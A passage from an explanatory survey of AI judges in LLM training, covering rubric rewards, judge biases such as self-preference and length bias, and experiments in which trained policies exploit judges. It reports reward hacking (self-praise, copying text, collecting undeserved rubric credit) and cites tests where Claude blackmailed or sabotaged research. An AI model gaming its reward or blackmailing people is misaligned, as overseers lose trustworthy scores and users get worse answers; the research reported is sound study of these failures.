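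A stronger teacher may account for some of Lee and colleagues' results. Their starting model for summaries had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' 79% of the time. The team did not test whether imitating summaries by PaLM 2 L would have worked as well. But a stronger teacher cannot explain the result for direct feedback on helpful dialogue, where raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

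Imitation also requires a better model to imitate, which the developer of the most capable model does not have. Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to help when the labels are accurate and the sampled answers include some very good ones.

### Rubric rewards

A judge that gives a single rating has to decide for itself what matters. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) of the data company Scale AI instead gave the judge a rubric for each question. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

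r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table uses three of the question's seven criteria, with the weights from the training runs. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full dose. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the calculation.

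| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0/2.7 = 0.37** | **1.7/2.7 = 0.63** |

Answer B gets the higher reward, as it should. But if every other answer in a GRPO group scored zero, training would reinforce answer A, despite its risky recommendation.

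Some rubrics include faults to avoid. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), GPT-4 checks each criterion separately, and an answer with enough faults can score below zero. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each fault avoided, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For any one prompt, their score is a shifted and rescaled version of the HealthBench score, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either.

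Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. It scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that only rated answers from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. Rubrics by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%, but rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers led to a score of 32.0%. The quality of a rubric therefore depended on expert knowledge, even when a model wrote it.

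Imitating expert answers gave the lowest score, 20.4%. Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitation matches feedback therefore does not hold for every task and source of answers.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning what that judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, provides more independent evidence. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on it by up to 7% relative to training with simple ratings.

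Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### How laboratories use AI judges now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The current version, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors. According to Anthropic, the earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes cases. The company uses it at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers.

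Filtering training data with an AI judge has sometimes been less useful than rewriting the data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or otherwise misbehaving in fictional tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and used an AI judge to keep only those in which the model behaved well. Training on the remaining transcripts reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations.

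A different dataset, made up of conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, worked much better. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. Training on the rewritten conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The rewriting closely resembles the first stage of the 2022 method.

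For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek moved from a reward model trained on AI comparisons, in DeepSeek-R1, to having the policy grade answers itself, in DeepSeek-V4.

### From a principle to a verdict

The original Constitutional AI method loses information at each step between a written principle and a reward. The feedback model compares two answers using one randomly chosen principle, so the winner can violate another. The label does not include the reason for the choice or show whether the winner was acceptable, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. The reward model is then trained on the labels without the principles, and its single score combines the principles with weights that nobody chose. If a policy becomes preachy, its developers cannot tell from the scores which principle was responsible.

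Rubrics preserve more of this information because developers can see which criteria an answer met, but they still depend on the judge applying each criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of their panel of three stronger models. On answers to medical questions, GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. All three were more often too lenient than too strict, especially Qwen. In 37.1% of its verdicts, Qwen marked a criterion as met when the panel had marked it as unmet, and in 1.0% it did the reverse.

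### The same rule in a longer list

How a judge applies a rule also depends on which other rules it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant says it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

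In another case on the project's website, Liao and colleagues show an assistant telling a user who feels "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged that this advice could encourage illegal behaviour when it was given only the rule on that subject. With the full list of rules, it described the advice as safe.

A conversation that breaks one rule also breaks the set, so a consistent judge that finds a violation of one rule should also find a violation of the set. The judges' verdicts on the set conflicted with their verdicts on individual rules in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had all 57.

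Some of this increase would occur even if the other rules had no influence. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its checks of a single rule, and these errors are independent. After 57 separate checks, it would report at least one violation in 68% of conversations that break no rules.

However, Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing how often a judge found violations of the same rule in the two settings. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant difference, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient in the full set. The judges' overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the verdicts on individual rules that they gave in the same response, so they were combining their verdicts correctly but applying the rules differently in the two settings.

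The Model Spec has no answer key, so it is unclear which verdicts are right. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "Be creative", which a judge may apply too strictly when it sees no other rule. But all six judges also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given, where missing a violation could be serious.

The problem could also affect rubric rewards. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score, although their rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria.

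Liao and colleagues required their judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, which made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training the open model Gemma-4-31B to match its own single-rule verdicts worked better, reducing its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The researchers also had a model rewrite the rules to reduce ambiguity, and it added explicit priorities and exceptions. The two best versions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent, while making 4% newly inconsistent. The researchers did not train any policies with the improved judges.

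Rewriting rules is also risky. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that small edits to a rubric can change a judge's verdicts while its benchmark scores stay steady.

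## Biases of AI judges

Researchers have paid most attention to five biases of AI judges. *Order bias* is a preference for the first answer in the prompt or, less often, the last. *Length bias* is a preference for longer answers, and *formatting bias* is a preference for headings, bold type and bullet points over plain prose. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and *family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models.

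A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be right, because longer answers are often more complete. Researchers therefore need ways to separate bias from good judgement. They detect order bias by showing the judge the same answers in reverse order, and length or formatting bias by rewriting an answer so that only its length or formatting changes. They can also compare the judge's verdicts with those of people or of control judges, which are other models that grade the same answers.

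### Order, length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used matched rewrites to test five models from 2024 and 2025. For the length test, a model padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding facts. For the formatting test, each judge saw the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. The judges could also declare a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

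| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Easier reading may therefore not fully explain the judges' preference for formatting. The direction of length bias varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring the shorter version. All five judges could still recognise a complete answer, choosing it at least 88% of the time over a version cut to about 40% of its length.

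Soumik measured order bias by showing the judges two identical answers, and found a bias of at most 0.04. This is an easy test, since a judge can see that the answers are the same and call a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 2,205 pairs of different answers in seven languages and found a larger effect. When shown each pair in both orders, its 12 judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in only 4.2%. Small models had the strongest bias, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer. Some judges with no overall bias were still unstable, such as Qwen3-32B, which changed about a third of its verdicts when the order changed.

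In the same project, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and human annotators did so in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap was practically zero when the two answers were close in length, but reached 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long. In Hindi, the gap reversed because the annotators chose longer answers especially often. Comparisons like these show how judges differ from people on real answers, but they cannot isolate the effect of length because longer answers also differ in content.

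Newer models also rate longer answers more highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, although this may be partly because longer answers were more complete.

### Self-recognition

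*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that judges favour their own text partly because they can recognise it. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries without saying who had written them. In one task, the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another, the better one. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from those written by people, and they also showed the most self-preference in these comparisons. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

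To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. Self-preference rose and fell with recognition, even on articles the researchers had not used for fine-tuning. The trend also held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also change its verdict. When Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with the wrong author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one of the two datasets. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections made by models, which removes most clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared without labels, but the label "self" raised scores and the label "other" lowered them, regardless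 of which model made the selection.

In the medical study, however, naming the model behind every answer slightly reduced self-preference. A judge may not associate itself with a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as readily as with the word "self". Whatever the reason, hiding the names would not have reduced the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured.

### Better answers or biased judges?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. GPT-4 probably wrote better summaries than Llama 2, and an unbiased judge would have chosen them too. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers therefore does not show that the judge is biased.

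Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places, and the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.32. Qwen's answers were the weakest, and it ranked them above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but the other judges did so even less often.

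Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors. The other judges placed its answers second on average, so the gap between their ranking and its own was only 0.97 places. Because an answer ranked second can rise only one place, Opus favoured itself almost as much as this measure allows.

The result was similar when the judges had no rubric. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. But these numbers measure only disagreement among AI judges. GPT-5.6 Sol might reward something that doctors also value and the other judges overlook. The doctors' review of the answers was not yet complete.

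*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. Twelve models wrote code for programming problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of a set of tests. On tests that the code had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own code 1.8 times as often as it wrongly passed code by unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20, although GPT-5 made few mistakes of either kind and judged 97% of all cases correctly.

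A strong model's failures may also be subtler and so harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in every group that contained its failures. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was above 7 among the easiest cases but only 1.1 among the hardest. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two of the 12 were significantly above 1.

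Self-preference can also affect rubric scores that no program can check. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 and that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, overrated its own by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias.

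#### Uncertainty about hard questions

A judge without an answer key has to work out what is correct. A model that misunderstood a question when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and may accept any plausible wrong answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of self-preference this explains. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again.

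On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 35.5% of the time, and chose other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than it chose those of other models. Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models released before 2025, controlling for how often a model chose other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Larger models tended to show more self-preference after this control.

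Self-preference reversed on news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had first found it. GPT-4 was about 18 percentage points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it had written that summary than when another model had on one dataset, and 23 points less likely on the other.

This control helps explain why judges accept their own bad answers. But when a policy learns from its own verdicts, training reinforces any wrong answer the judge accepts, whether the judge favours its own work or fails to detect the mistake. The full 62.0% is therefore more relevant than the 19.3 points for someone using a model to grade itself. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any models to test this.

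#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead paired answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with others rated equal, seeing each pair in both orders.

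Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time. When it compared two answers by other models, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time. The difference is a bias score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score, −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

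Seven of the 20 judges picked the clearly better answer in fewer than 80% of easy comparisons, so their bias scores mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08 and three were in between.

The baseline is presented as a way to remove general preferences for style, but it does not fully remove them. Each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It therefore corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the judge's preferences for style. A judge that likes bullet points will seem to favour itself if it uses them often, and to favour other models if it rarely uses them.

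### Relatives and students

A judge's preference for its own model family depends on more than a shared brand. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and control judges, and found a bias of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of 12 pairings between a judge and its own or a related model's answers. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

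Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often fine-tune a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, and may later use the stronger model as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues found in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that judges favour such students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

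The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% of the time when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 percentage points, or 20%, above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average for that student, the score is 20%.

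For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, but close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama were. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judges and the models that had generated the students' data, using GPT-4o and Gemini or related models.

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
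| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A judge can favour familiar writing habits without being able to identify whose they are. The judges did about as well as random guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers, so recognition does not explain these results well. Yet the students had picked up recognisable habits, because a small classifier could tell which of the three had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

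Leakage was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the students learned from a judge's preferences through DPO instead of imitating its answers. This weakens Sharma and colleagues' case for imitation over AI feedback. GPT-4 judged their final test, and it may have overrated the models that imitated its answers more than it overrated the models that learned from its preferences.

### Correcting the judge

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, disguising that text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. When they replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The same kind of edit had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so any loss of writing quality from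 the edits does not explain most of the change.

The researchers then disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both had the same style. Self-preference increased again. With the differences in style gone, the judges favoured the answer they agreed with, and a paraphrase cannot remove that agreement without changing what the answer says.

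Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four models that had strongly favoured their own answers. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, a debiasing prompt did not stop GPT-4 from favouring its students, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut the bias by more than half.

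Soumik gave judges a rubric, had them reason step by step, and asked for a second verdict with the answers in reverse order, recording a tie if the verdicts differed. On ordinary conversations, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. However, its formatting bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can thus become more accurate on average while rewarding a policy just as much for bullet points. Reversing the order can also discard correct verdicts. On a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, reversal alone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%.

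Reading a judge's explanations is not a reliable way to catch its mistakes either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations judges gave for verdicts that human annotators disagreed with. The readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of these explanations and the annotators' choice from only 2%, so most of the explanations supported the wrong verdict. Panels of different judges can reduce self-preference but do not eliminate it.

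### Which biases affect training

A bias that distorts comparisons between models may have little effect on training, because a bonus or penalty shared by every answer in a GRPO group cancels. GPT-5.6 Terra's strictness as a judge would cancel. It scored its own medical answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors.

A bonus for a feature that only some answers have does not cancel when the answers are compared. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the judge adds 0.2 to any answer with a bulleted list. If only the last two have one, they score 0.7 and 0.6, so the third answer outranks the best one and the worst ties with it.

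| Answer | Quality | Correct advantage | Judge's score | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no list | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, no list | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.41 |
| C, list | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.41 |
| D, list | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training no longer reinforces the best answer or discourages the worst. It now reinforces C and discourages B, although they are equally good, so the policy learns only to use lists from this group.

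Length and formatting are the most obvious concerns because they vary between a policy's answers and are easy to change. Order bias does not arise when the judge scores each answer separately, and it mostly adds noise when the judge compares pairs in random order.

Self-preference may only partly cancel when a judge scores a group of answers from the same policy. A bonus for authorship alone cancels because every answer has the same author. But the answers can differ in how closely they match the judge's style and in whether they contain mistakes the judge would also make, and the bias from those differences remains. When developers train a reward model or use DPO on pairs of answers from different models, even a bonus for authorship alone affects the labels.

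The distortion from lists ends once every answer in a group has one, because the whole group then gets the same bonus. The policy keeps using lists because an answer without one would lose the bonus. The distortion from length has no such limit, because one answer can always be longer than the rest of its group.

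## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed judge

Most measurements of judge bias use answers that nobody has optimised for the judge's score. During training, a fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses while the policy gets thousands of chances to find them, so errors that were rare at the start can become common. How common they become depends partly on the judge's accuracy and partly on what its criteria leave out.

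### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, for 19,806 science prompts. In each subject they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. On the starting model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the three-model panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the panel was about 9 percentage points lower in medicine and 16 lower in science.

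The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from applying the criteria differently. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together.

Average scores don't show how much of what the policy is currently learning is real. For this, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these new credits the panel rejected, counting each by its weight in the rubric:

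exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria between steps 100 and 125, and all three panel members find that its answers don't meet four of them. The exploitation rate is then 40%. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the exploitation rate probably understates the problem.

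| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with the undeserved share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that larger policies did not exploit a reward model faster than smaller ones.

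Some of this may be ordinary grading error. A criterion whose verdict changes between two checks is more likely than most to be borderline, which may explain much of the flat 15–21% under GPT-OSS-120B. Once a policy stops making real improvements, a judge's random mistakes also make up a larger share of its new credits, even if the policy is not getting better at exploiting them.

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last check, when it scored 31.6%.

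### Which errors the policy finds

To find out why the judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them. A judge might give full credit for recommending a heart scan when the criterion also requires explaining why it is urgent. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but did not make the required point.

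GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies therefore seem to have produced more of what the judges already accepted by mistake, without discovering new kinds of trick. The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting a response with only one of two required elements. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore prevent many of the errors, but the researchers did not test this.

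Real judges have many weaknesses, which makes it hard to tell when a policy discovers a particular one. Wang and colleagues could tell because they had chosen the feature that earned a bonus of 0.5. Their policy was Qwen3-4B and their judge was Qwen3.5-27B. They counted hacking as starting when the bonus had noticeably inflated the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Hacking occurred in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

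The timing was related to how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers. These are the results for instruction-following tasks:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking |
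|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Praise of the answer itself | 0.53 | step 478 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, so it spreads even before the policy has learned to pursue the bonus. A feature that is more common in bad answers first has to overcome the penalty for those answers. In the three runs on health conversations, higher ratios also led to earlier hacking. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits how GRPO works.

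In five of the six runs, the feature spread rapidly once hacking began. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

Hacking also reduced performance on the task. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. A general benchmark could miss this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5%, compared with 8.5% for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policies had learned to satisfy.

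### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models check every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares the policy's normal answers with those it gives when shown the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy considered these answers with the rubric and without it:

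gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −0.60 without the rubric and −0.45 with it, the gap is −0.15. A gap of zero would mean that the policy already answers as if it could see the rubric. The gap with its sign reversed estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with the rubric and its answers without it.

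In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero midway through training and then levelled off or widened again. In every run, this turning point was within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it did not indicate that training should stop.

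Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but the researchers trained only one policy in each main setting and don't know how much the result would vary between runs. The measure also cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because it relies on the assumption that answers written with the rubric in view are worth imitating.

### When the rubric leaves things out

The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B could exploit such a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy's answers with those of the model before training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

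The panel also rated the answers on five qualities from 1 to 7, without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers were much longer, so length bias cannot explain why the panel preferred the original model, and may have reduced the difference. However, doctors did not make these comparisons, and they might have put more weight on completeness than the panel did. The researchers had checked the panel against human graders only on individual criteria.

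The rubrics help explain the result. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that penalise unwanted content, made up 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Its answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

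Under rubrics like these, an answer that lists ten possible diagnoses can earn credit for the two the rubric mentions and lose nothing for the other eight. Negative criteria can deter this only if the rubric writer anticipates the problem. The writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to accuracy or relevance. The HealthBench results don't resolve the question either. Criteria that reward including something carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, so a policy could raise its score by writing answers that are more complete but worse overall.

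In both subjects, overall quality still fell less than half as much with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, as with GPT-4o-mini. But even in the best run, the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.6% of the time.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubrics before training begins. Better judging cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and neither can rubric dropout, in which the judge uses a random part of the rubric at each training step.

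A single poorly chosen criterion can cause the same problem. Developers often want a model to answer questions from retrieved documents, and use a judge to check whether the documents support each answer. A passage copied word for word always passes this check, even if it doesn't answer the question. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models on simple measures of word overlap that approximate such criteria, and the models learned to copy. Their average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 51% before training to 21% after. Among twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

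In Nagori's experiments, adding a penalty for bad formatting to stop the gaming made the copying worse. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that only cleaned up the text. A widely used faithfulness measure also returned no score for 28–41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, so the quality scores were less complete than they seemed. The policies were trained to optimise word overlap, not a judge's verdicts, so the results concern the criterion more than any particular judge.

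### Policies that fooled the gold judge

These experiments depend on a gold measure that the policy has not learned to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which the policy had learned to exploit the gold judge. That judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge.

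The study tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 example answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The team then used the judges, without further changes, to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

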